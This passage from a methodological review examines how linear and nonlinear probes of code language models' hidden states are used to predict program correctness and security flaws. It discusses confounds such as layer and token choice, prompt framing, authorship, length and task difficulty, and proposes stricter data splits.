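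Each version of the programs needs two probes, one trained on the original programs and one trained on that version. Comparing them would help explain CodeLlama's fall from 77 to 36. If a new probe trained on Java programs with misleading names scored close to 77 on annotated Python with such names, the hidden states would still contain the type in a form that both languages share, but not where the original probe had learned to find it. If the new probe also scored about 36, the misleading names would have disrupted the shared representation. Running both probes on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the difference is already present before the model is trained.

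This design can't measure how the tokenizer affected the model during training. Researchers would have to train pairs of small code models on the same programs with different tokenizers, as Baeumel and colleagues did for addition.

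## Does the choice of layer, token and averaging change the result?

Even with a fixed input, researchers must choose which hidden states to give the probe. Probes that predict whether a program is correct provide the best evidence on how much this choice matters, because researchers have studied this property with many of the same models and benchmarks but used different hidden-state vectors.

### The first correctness probes

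Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, had five code models write ten solutions to each task and labelled the solutions by running tests. Their probe, a network with two hidden layers, received the hidden state from the code model's last layer for the last token of the response. They chose the last layer because it is closest to the model's output. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the probe was 73% to 79% accurate.

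When Bui and colleagues trained the probe on MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 interview-style ones, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have been more accurate. DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, for example, got 79% of its HumanEval attempts right, but the probe was 65% accurate. Bui and colleagues suggest that different prompt templates in the two benchmarks contributed to the drop, but the tasks also differ.

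They also tested other layers and token positions. On standalone tasks, the best layer tested was 16 in CodeLlama, 20 in DeepSeek Coder and 28 in Magicoder. At the last layer, F1 scores for four token positions ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 in CodeLlama but only from 0.74 to 0.78 in Magicoder. The last token of the code was the best position in all three models. In a follow-up, *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025), the same group, Vu, Bui and colleagues, trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The last token of the whole response did best there instead in DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder.

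Vu and colleagues conclude that no fixed position suits every model. Their method, AutoProbe, learns how much weight to give hidden states from several layers and token positions, so the researcher does not have to choose one. But the learned weights also give the probe more capacity to learn the task by itself, which makes a control task more important.

### From pairs of programs to a direction

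In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) look, without training a classifier, for a direction in hidden-state space along which correct programs score higher than incorrect ones.

They pair a correct and an incorrect program for each of several tasks and run both through the model. At a given layer, let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the hidden states for the two programs in pair i, let δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and let δ̄ be the average of these differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most:

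v_PCA = the vector v of length one that maximizes Σᵢ ((δᵢ − δ̄) · v)²

Ribeiro and colleagues, in their 2026 follow-up, compare this with a simpler method, the mean difference:

v_MD = average of hᵢ⁺ − average of hᵢ⁻ = δ̄

In both cases, a program x gets the score

s(x) = σ (h(x) · v) / ‖v‖

For the mean difference, σ is 1. PCA doesn't determine which end of the direction means "correct", so σ is whichever of 1 and −1 gives most of the correct programs high scores.

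The mean difference and PCA can find different directions in the same data. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and three pairs of programs have the differences (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2). The mean difference is (1, 0), the correctness direction. PCA first subtracts that mean, leaving (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2), so it returns the length direction. If the order of subtraction varied at random between pairs, the first number would switch between 1 and −1 and PCA could find correctness, but only if it varied more than length. The mean difference, however, also includes every other property that differs on average between the correct and incorrect programs.

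Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested a direction by scoring four programs for the same task, one correct and three incorrect, and checking whether the correct one scored highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They used PCA and the last token, and chose the layer on separate validation tasks. Accuracy was 50.3% to 56.3% on BigCodeBench, whose Python tasks require external libraries, and 41.4% to 60.7% on HumanEval.

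### 576 configurations

These results came from a single way of extracting the direction. Ribeiro and colleagues varied it with the same four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the same two benchmarks. They compared the two construction methods and two places to read the hidden states: the last token, and the average over the response. They also varied the prompt, which they call the framing:

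- **Neutral:** the prompt contains only the task and the program.
- **Concept:** the prompt asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of correctness in the code is".
- **Function:** the prompt tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation, followed by a program of that kind.

The function framing reveals the answer, so they used it to fit directions but not to test them. With three framings for fitting, two for testing and three sources of fitting data, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 set-ups for each model and benchmark, or 576 in total.

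The next table shows four of them on BigCodeBench, with directions fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark. Each figure is the percentage of tasks on which the correct program scored highest.

| Method and location | Framing, fit → test | Mistral | Qwen | CodeLlama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, last token (as in 2025) | Neutral → concept | 42.7 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| PCA, last token | Concept → concept | 62.6 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
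| Mean difference, last token | Concept → concept | 66.0 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Mean difference, average | Neutral → neutral | 73.5 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |

The largest change for Mistral, almost 20 points, comes from using the same framing for fitting and testing. The last token is at or near the end of the program in the neutral framing, but at the end of the unfinished sentence about correctness in the concept framing. The 2025 configuration therefore fitted its direction at one kind of position and tested it at another.

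The last row has the highest accuracy of all 24 in-distribution configurations for every model. Picking the best of 24 results tends to overstate accuracy, but the same configuration is unlikely to be best for all four models by chance. The choice of configuration also changes how the models rank. Mistral, the only general-purpose model, is slightly ahead of the three code models in the first row but third in the last.

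Even the first row doesn't match the earlier paper, which reported 51.1% for Mistral and 56.3% for OpenCoder. Ribeiro and colleagues first reproduced the published accuracies, then rebuilt the prompts, for instance by using the models' chat templates instead of plain text. Accuracy fell by 8 to 17 points, most likely because of this formatting change, which is the same in all 576 configurations.

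### When a choice has no effect on average

To find out which choices matter most, Ribeiro and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in accuracy among the choices and their combinations. For directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the choice of where to read the hidden states accounts for less than 1% of the variation by itself, but its combination with the benchmark accounts for 12%.

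Such a combined effect is called an interaction. Suppose a probe of the last token scores 50% on one benchmark and 70% on another, while a probe of the average over tokens scores 70% and 50%. The mean accuracy is then 60% for each location and for each benchmark. Knowing only the location or only the benchmark doesn't help to predict the accuracy, but knowing both predicts it exactly, so the interaction would account for all the variation.

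The real results are similar. These are the ranges across the four models for the mean difference with neutral framing:

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

Averaging works better on BigCodeBench, but the last token works better on HumanEval. Pooling the benchmarks might lead a researcher to conclude that the choice hardly matters.

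The framing used for fitting accounts for less than 1% of the variation in results by itself, but its combination with the framing used for testing accounts for 15%, the largest share of any single term. Terms that involve the benchmark add up to 47%, although the benchmark alone accounts for less than 1%. The construction method is the only choice for which the same option was better on both benchmarks, with the mean difference generally beating PCA.

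### Fitting the direction on other data

The configuration that scores 73.5% for Mistral scores 36.3% when the direction comes from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and is tested on BigCodeBench. CodeLlama and OpenCoder fall to about 41%. When the direction comes from a third source, a set of tasks and solutions written by a language model, the same configuration scores between 16% and 28% across the four models.

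Other configurations transfer better in some models. With the mean difference, averaging and the concept framing, Mistral scores 64.6% when the probe is fitted on BigCodeBench and 60.0% when it is fitted on MBPP+. But in OpenCoder the same change of data lowers accuracy from 67.0% to 34.2%. The best configuration on familiar data is not always the best on new data, and a configuration that works well in one model can fail in another.

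Averaged over all configurations, accuracy on BigCodeBench is 52% with directions from the same benchmark, 35% with directions from MBPP+ and 22% with directions from the synthetic set. The corresponding figures for HumanEval are 50%, 43% and 42%. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate that the source of the data explains 75% of the variation on BigCodeBench but only 18% on HumanEval.

Some of this may be due to the amount of data rather than its source. The 2025 study, whose data the follow-up largely reuses, fitted its directions on 46 tasks for BigCodeBench, 24 for MBPP+ and only 5 for the synthetic set. For HumanEval, where changing the source reduces performance less, the in-distribution directions came from only 15 tasks. Fitting every direction on the same number of tasks would separate the two effects.

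### Programs that differ only in the fault

A correct program and a failed attempt at the same task can differ in algorithm, structure and variable names as well as in correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner direction from pairs that differ only in the fault, so they made their own:

1. They applied one of 20 small edits to a correct solution, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, deleting a statement or changing a constant. In the three-line snippet, changing `>` to `<` would be an edit of this kind.
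2. They ran the benchmark's tests and kept only the edited programs, or mutants, that failed. This left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
3. For a second version of the data, they had a larger Qwen model rewrite mutants without changing their behaviour.
4. They kept a rewritten program only if it failed the tests in the same way as the mutant it came from.

Mean-difference directions fitted on the unrewritten pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with an average accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval across models, framings and locations. The mutants therefore contain a consistent signal.

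When used to choose the correct program from BigCodeBench's usual four candidates, the direction fitted on that benchmark's mutants succeeded on only 19.6% of tasks, which is worse than guessing. Directions fitted on the benchmark's ordinary pairs averaged 56.7%. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where the success rate was 47.6% with mutants and 52.8% with ordinary pairs.

Part of the fall from 83.3% to 19.6% occurs because a test pair has two programs and the benchmark task has four. A direction that ranked the correct program above each incorrect one 83.3% of the time would rank it above all three 58% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Success on mutants is therefore about as impressive as the 56.7% for ordinary pairs, but the failure to transfer is still severe.

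The choice of layer explains part of the mutant direction's low accuracy. The layer that best separated mutants worked poorly on the benchmark's candidates, and choosing the layer on benchmark tasks instead raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even with the best possible layer, the mutant direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary pairs. Using PCA or adding the rewritten mutants made almost no difference.

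Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging whether an independent attempt is correct. They also acknowledge that their edits may not resemble the mistakes models make. For example, a direction might detect stray `return None` statements, which would be of little use for spotting a well-written program that solves the wrong problem.

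### Could the direction detect who wrote the program?

In both studies, the correct program in each benchmark task is the benchmark's reference solution, and the three incorrect programs are failed attempts by language models. The ordinary pairs used to fit the direction also match a reference solution with a failed model attempt. A direction that only separated model-written code from reference solutions could therefore be enough to select the correct program every time.

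The 2025 results suggest that such a cue exists on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also ranked the four candidates by the probability each model assigned to their text. The reference solution came first in only 5% to 6% of tasks, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models usually assigned a higher probability to at least one failed attempt. On HumanEval the reference solution came first in 21% to 37% of tasks, so it stood out much less.

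The next table groups the average accuracy of mean-difference directions by who wrote the programs used to fit them.

| Fitting data | Correct program | Incorrect program | BigCodeBench (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | Reference | Written by other models | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+ | Reference | Written by GPT-4 | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic | Written by a Llama model | Written by the same model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
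| Mutants of the same benchmark | Reference | Edited reference | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Mutants and rewritten mutants | Reference | Edited reference, some rewritten by Qwen | 19.0 | 48.5 |

On BigCodeBench, only the two sources that contrast reference solutions with independent attempts by models do better than guessing. On HumanEval, where the reference solutions are less unusual for the models, all five sources work to some extent. These results are consistent with authorship being a strong cue on BigCodeBench and a weak one on HumanEval. A strong authorship cue could also explain why averaging helps on BigCodeBench, since style is spread over a whole program.

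The last row is evidence against this explanation. Qwen's rewriting should have given the incorrect programs some of a model's style, but accuracy on BigCodeBench didn't improve. However, the rewritten programs keep the reference solution's algorithm, and the fitting data still includes the unrewritten mutants, so any contrast in authorship is weaker than in the first two rows.

A fairer comparison uses programs written by the same model. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task and used the directions to rank them. This table shows how often the top-ranked program passed the tests when the directions were fitted on ordinary pairs from the same benchmark.

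| Model | BigCodeBench, random choice (%) | BigCodeBench, direction (%) | HumanEval, random choice (%) | HumanEval, direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5 | 1.4 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 4.9 | 64.5 | 85.1 |
| CodeLlama | 1.6 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction did worse than a random choice for all four models, although it had easily beaten random choice when the programs had different authors. The evidence is weak because the test used only one split of the data and few programs passed. The gap is about 8 of 367 tasks for Mistral and about 3 for the other models. Qwen's direction also ranked a correct program among the top five in 16.9% of tasks, better than the methods that don't use hidden states. On HumanEval, the direction improved Qwen's results a great deal but made OpenCoder's worse.

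Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues mention the origin of the candidates as a threat to validity, but neither study tests whether the directions detect authorship. Researchers could test this by replacing each reference solution with a model-written program that passes the tests. They would need other BigCodeBench tasks, because the three models that supplied the incorrect programs all failed every task in the existing set.

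This objection doesn't apply to Bui and colleagues' results, because the same model wrote all the programs that each probe had to classify. Their probe could instead use differences between tasks, which can't help when all four candidates answer the same task.

### One token or the whole program?

Averaging hidden states gives every token equal weight and ignores their order. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis by Thomas Klassert, tests whether a probe that processes the hidden states in order can do better. Klassert generated ten responses per problem with each of four models released in 2025 and used hidden states only from the last layer. The simpler probes, built from decision trees, received the hidden state of one token or the concatenated states of two. The sequence probe was an LSTM, a recurrent network, which processed the hidden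 states from the start of the code to the end of the response.

The table gives the AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

| Hidden states used | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron-3-Nano | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| First token of the code | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Last token of the code | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
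| Last token of the response | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| First and last tokens of the response | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| All tokens from the start of the code, in order | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The sequence probe scores lower than the best single-token probe in every model, by 0.11 in Nemotron. On BigCodeBench, where scores are much lower, reading only the hidden states at line breaks and at the final token raised scores for three of the four models, but by less than 0.03. Klassert suggests that neighbouring hidden states carry much the same information, so longer sequences mainly add noise. The LSTM may also have been harder to train, since it takes in far more inputs but has the same number of labels to learn from.

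This seems to conflict with the gain of more than 20 points from averaging on BigCodeBench, but the experiments differ in several ways. Klassert didn't test a plain average, and each probe in the thesis classified programs from a single model. If averaging helped Ribeiro and colleagues mainly by collecting traces of style, it should help less when one model wrote all the programs. Adding a plain average to the thesis's comparison would test this.

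The token position also determines what a probe can measure. The hidden state at the first response token depends only on the prompt and that token, so all responses to a problem that begin with the same token share one vector. A probe can't separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones, but it can still reach an AUROC of 0.86 by identifying which problems the model tends to solve. At the end of the response, a probe could use both the problem and the program, and the AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes.

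Klassert also trained and tested probes on tokens drawn at random between the start of the code and the end of the response. The AUROC for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for tokens close to the end. The signal therefore extends beyond a few special positions, though it is strongest near the end.

### Ruling out an artefact of extraction

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend choosing the token position and framing on validation data for each model and benchmark, and reporting accuracy for the whole range of configurations. They also recommend reporting the accuracy gap between the layer chosen in validation and the best layer on the test data. For the BigCodeBench mutants, this gap was 17 points, so reporting only the best layer would have nearly doubled the apparent accuracy.

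Testing many configurations guards against a lucky or unlucky choice, but not against a cue that all the configurations share. If the reference solutions have a recognizable style, it could raise accuracy in all 24 in-distribution configurations on BigCodeBench. Researchers who want to claim that a model represents correctness should therefore also report accuracy on correct and incorrect programs written by the same model for the same task, controlling for length.

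Researchers should test an untrained copy of the model in the same configurations and select its best one in the same way. Averaging might help an untrained network too, because an average preserves a rough record of which tokens occur. Comparing the trained network's best configuration with an arbitrary one from the untrained network would then exaggerate the effect of training.

The exact prompt and the subtoken whose hidden state the probe reads also matter. "Last token" can mean the end of the code, the end of a question about the code or a marker from the chat template, so two studies that use the term may be probing different hidden states.

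A comparison between models needs a separate configuration for each one, chosen on validation tasks. Qwen leads Mistral by 4 points in the best BigCodeBench configuration. This would be stronger evidence that Qwen represents correctness better if the lead also held in most of the other configurations and with directions fitted on other data. However, Mistral leads by 2 points in the 2025 configuration, as rerun in 2026.

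## Is the probe reading length, names or difficulty instead?

A probe may score well by picking up program length or task difficulty, since long programs tend to have deeper syntax trees and hard tasks lead to more wrong programs. Even the best choice of layer and token can't rule this out. Researchers can measure how well such a cue predicts the label on its own, or choose data in which it doesn't predict the label.

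### A baseline for every task

In 2022, Troshin and Chirkova tried to make a simple baseline as strong as possible for each of their eight tasks. The last column gives the error of a linear probe of CodeT5, one of the better code models they tested.

| What the probe predicts | Baseline | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| A token's position in the syntax tree | Most common position for that subtoken | 1.3% |
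| Depth of the syntax tree | Number of tokens | 0.86 levels |
| Whether a variable is declared | Always "declared" | 1.4% |
| Data flow between two tokens | Most common answer for those two tokens | 16.1% |
| A variable's hidden name | Word counts | 16.2% |
| Whether a variable is the wrong one | Word counts | 4.6% |
| Whether a program is accepted or wrong | Word counts | 22.8% |
| Whether a function is readable | Word counts | 22.1% |

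The word-count baseline uses counts of subtokens, with less weight for those that occur in most programs (tf-idf). On the last two tasks, the probes barely beat this baseline, and BERT did about as well as the models trained on code.

The result for accepted and wrong programs is the more informative of the two. The data is 934 Python submissions to a single contest problem, which asks whether every character in a string has an identical neighbour. An error of 22.8% is well below the 41% from always answering "accepted", but word counts do nearly as well. Task difficulty can't help prediction here either, because all the programs attempt the same problem. The readability data has only 200 functions, so each error rate is uncertain by about 3 points and the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

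Troshin and Chirkova found that hiding punctuation did far more harm than hiding keywords, but their masking experiment doesn't rule out surface cues. They replaced every keyword with the word "MASK", so a probe could still use the number of keywords and the approximate length of the program. The tests with misleading names in *TypeProbe* showed that names can act as a cue too.

Three-layer probes did clearly better than linear ones only on data flow, so the poor results on the last two tasks don't seem to come from using linear probes.

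### Predicting success before the model writes any code

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, by Carlo Di Cicco, examines prompt length in detail. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40% of its first programs passed the tests. Di Cicco then used a linear probe to predict each result from the hidden state of the last prompt token, which the model computes before it writes any code.

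Prompt length alone gives an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.657. Guessing gives 0.5, so a probe could beat guessing by measuring only the prompt's length.

Di Cicco removes this cue by residualization, which subtracts from each number in the hidden state whatever a straight line can predict from length:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

Here hⱼ is one of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The values aⱼ and bⱼ come from an ordinary regression on the training tasks.

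Suppose three training prompts have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and a particular number in the hidden state is 1 for the first prompt, 3 for the second and 2 for the third. The least-squares line is 1 + 0.005n, where n is the number of tokens, and it predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Subtracting these predictions leaves −0.5, 1 and −0.5. For a test prompt with 400 tokens and a value of 3.5, the same line predicts 3 and leaves 0.5.

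The probe's AUC was 0.881 on the original hidden states and 0.842 on hidden states residualized against length. If hard tasks tend to have long prompts, removing length also removes some information about difficulty, so the drop of 0.039 isn't an exact measure of how much the probe relied on length.

Residualization also removes only the linear effect of length. In the example, the remaining values are highest for the middle prompt, so they still depend on length nonlinearly. Di Cicco therefore trained three nonlinear models on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. This is better evidence than the residualization. It shows that length predicts success poorly even when a model can fit a nonlinear relationship, so length is very unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.842.

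### Choosing a layer without looking at the test data

Di Cicco tried eight layers and five strengths of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Reporting the combination that does best on the test tasks would inflate the score. Suppose all eight layers have a true AUC of 0.85, but chance moves each test score by about 0.04 in either direction. If these errors were independent, the highest of the eight scores would average about 0.91.

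Nested cross-validation keeps this choice away from the test data:

1. Set aside 20% of the tasks, which here is 89.
2. Split the other 355 into five parts. Train each combination of layer and penalty on four parts, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
3. Train a new probe with the best combination on all 355 tasks.
4. Score this probe once on the 89 tasks.

Di Cicco repeated the procedure 50 times with different random splits and averaged the results. The layers differed little, with average validation scores between 0.873 and 0.878, and no layer was chosen in more than 16 of the 50 rounds. Choosing the layer on the test data would probably have done little harm here. Troshin and Chirkova used a simpler safeguard. They chose the layer on one quarter of the data and reported results from the other three quarters.

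The stated uncertainty of ±0.008 describes how the average varies over random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, a standard formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.03, which is still far smaller than the difference between this average and the result for prompt length.

### Correct code or an easy task?

Each task appears only once in Di Cicco's probing data, so the labels don't separate the correctness of the program from the difficulty of the task. The hidden state also can't reflect a mistake the model makes later, while writing the program.

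A probe could score highly by detecting only a task's rough difficulty. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard. Suppose the three groups were equally large and the model solved 80%, 35% and 5% of them, or 40% overall. A probe that detected only the group would have an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the residualized probe. Di Cicco reports no baseline that uses these groups.

The label may also partly reflect the length the solution needed, since Di Cicco stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a severe case of this problem on school mathematics. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct.

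The wording of a task can reveal a lot about its difficulty without any information from the network. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also predicted success on LiveCodeBench before generation, but included a baseline that used word counts from the prompt. They labelled each task by whether at least one of five programs passed.

| Model | Prompt length | Word counts | Linear probe |
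|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The AUROC for length is close to Di Cicco's, but word counts score much higher and beat the probe of the third model. Without a word-count baseline for Qwen3-4B, Di Cicco's 0.842 doesn't show that the network has computed anything that couldn't be predicted from the task's vocabulary.

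A task's difficulty for a model can differ from its difficulty for people. On mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on a model's own successes predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Hidden states may therefore encode which tasks a particular model tends to solve. That information would help in choosing a model for a task, even if it doesn't show whether a particular program is correct.

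### Several programs for the same task

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separate correctness from task difficulty. They had two models each write ten programs per task and kept all programs for a task on the same side of the training and test split. They then computed both a pooled AUROC, which compares programs across all tasks, and a within-task AUROC, which compares only correct and incorrect programs for the same task, so difficulty can't help.

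The table gives averages over Python, C++ and Java. In the last row, the model reads the finished program and a question about whether it is correct.

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Within task | gpt-oss, pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the task prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Last token of the question | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

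At the end of the task prompt, Qwen3-Coder's pooled score is close to Di Cicco's 0.881, but its within-task score is close to chance because all ten programs for a task share one prompt and should share one hidden state. Giving the probe access to the finished program raises the pooled score by only 0.004. For this model, nearly all of the probe's apparent ability to recognize correct code comes from recognizing tasks.

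The results for gpt-oss don't fit that explanation. At the last token of the code, the probe ranks a correct program above an incorrect one for the same task 78% of the time. This falls to 62% when Campos and colleagues train the probe on one programming language and test it on another, so part of the signal seems specific to a language. They include no baseline based on the length or words of the program, so it's unclear how much of the 78% requires the network.

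Kirin applied the same test to a logic task, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. Across 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question and the model's confidence in its tokens predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. However, the probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this result because both answers are to the same question. But a language model fine-tuned on the same visible text did about as well, so the wording can explain it.

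Small mutations are another control, since they leave most of a program's style unchanged. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used them to support a link between its probes' signal and correctness in six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in masked text. However, the probes had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence.

### Security flaws and the code that fixes them

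Researchers who probe for security flaws often compare a vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two versions share a project, a purpose and most of their text, so a probe can't use these to tell them apart. But programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check, and a probe could use that added code to identify the repaired version.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested linear probes of 67 models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, with no project in both the training and test data. At their best layers, the probes gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 76% to 83% of pairs. Scoring by word counts did so in 73%. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always picking the shorter version as the vulnerable one would beat both.

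Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked at two smaller groups of pairs:

| Pairs | Median probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% (564 pairs) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| The repair removed code (125 pairs) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Cichoń and Dmitruk report a score of 0.5 for a length rule on the matched pairs, which seems too low. If both groups come from the same 1,000 pairs, as the percentages suggest, the repaired version is shorter in at most 125 of the 564 matched pairs. Picking the shorter version as the unrepaired one would then be right at least 78% of the time, the same as the median probe. A probe may not detect such small differences in length, but it could still detect an added check. The second row is the better test, and there the probes do little better than guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that the probes depend on code that a repair adds, and they report no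 results for an untrained network.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that correctly ordered 87% to 88% of pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, but a probe of isolated functions had an AUROC of only 0.648. Both results are possible because scores can differ more between functions than between two versions of the same function. If one function scores 5.1 before its repair and 5.0 after it, and another scores 2.1 and 2.0, both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates vulnerable from repaired code. In Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, the task that programs share predicts the label. Here, knowing the function doesn't help predict the label, because each function appears once as vulnerable and once as repaired.

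Melo and colleagues also regressed out length, which left the best AUROC for isolated functions at 0.64 to 0.66 in all eight models. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the modest score, but they give no length-controlled figure for the 87% to 88%. They note that their direction may partly capture how code changes in general, and that comparing it with ordinary refactoring would help test this.

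Simple baselines are especially strong in vulnerability detection. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, a classifier that used 23 code metrics, such as the number of loops, reached an F1 score of 20.3 out of 100 on PrimeVul, a benchmark of C and C++ functions. The best fine-tuned language model scored 20.7, and random guessing scored 4.4. These models were not probes, but a probe tested on the same data should also have to beat the code-metrics classifier.

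### Shared projects and near-copies

If functions from one project appear in both the training and test data, a probe may recognize the project's style or a near-copy of a training example. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) estimated the first effect directly with a probe trained on PrimeVul. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points when every project was kept on one side of the split. For one model, accuracy was about 6 points lower on the test set, which contains newer code, than in cross-validation (60.0% against 66.2%). Shared projects therefore seem to matter less than changes in code over time, although the test set may differ in other ways too.

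The probe's accuracy was 60.0%, but it gave both versions the same label in about three quarters of pairs, despite the repair. It labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3%.

Near-copies don't always raise a probe's score. Memorization helps when a copy has the same label, but a repaired function has the opposite label from its vulnerable version, so a probe that memorized one would tend to get the other wrong. In Melo and colleagues' study, keeping the two versions together rather than separating them changed the AUROC by 0.055 when the probe used the last token and by 0.016 when it used an average.

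A stricter test also uses types of flaw that the probes weren't trained on. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) trained probes on four types of flaw in Python and kept each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. On 147 real flaws of other types, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version 61% to 67% of the time. This suggests that some signal carries over to new projects and new types of flaw, but it is modest, and code added by the repairs could account for some of it.

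### A split that separates the explanations

The most useful data for testing a correctness probe has several programs per task, all written by the same model, with at least one that passes and one that fails. Researchers should keep each task and its near-copies on the same side of the train/test split and report the within-task AUROC. Programs for the same task can still differ in length and vocabulary, so researchers should run the same test on predictors based on word counts and length. It would also help to report results separately for pairs in which the correct program is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, because a probe that relies on length should do well on one group and badly on the other.

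This design doesn't work for hidden states from before generation, because all programs for a task then share the same vector. Researchers would have to vary the prompt instead. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides suitable material, since it makes small changes to coding prompts and trains probes on the last prompt token to predict whether the resulting code will work and be secure. If some wordings of a task lead to correct code and others don't, a probe that recognizes only the task can't tell which are which. Researchers should test the probe on tasks left out of training, since a random split could put one wording of a task in the training set and another in the test set.

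For security flaws, each project should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which also keeps the flawed and repaired versions of each function together. The test set should contain as many repairs that remove code as repairs that add it. A probe that only detects added checks would then distinguish the flawed version from the repaired one with about 50% accuracy.
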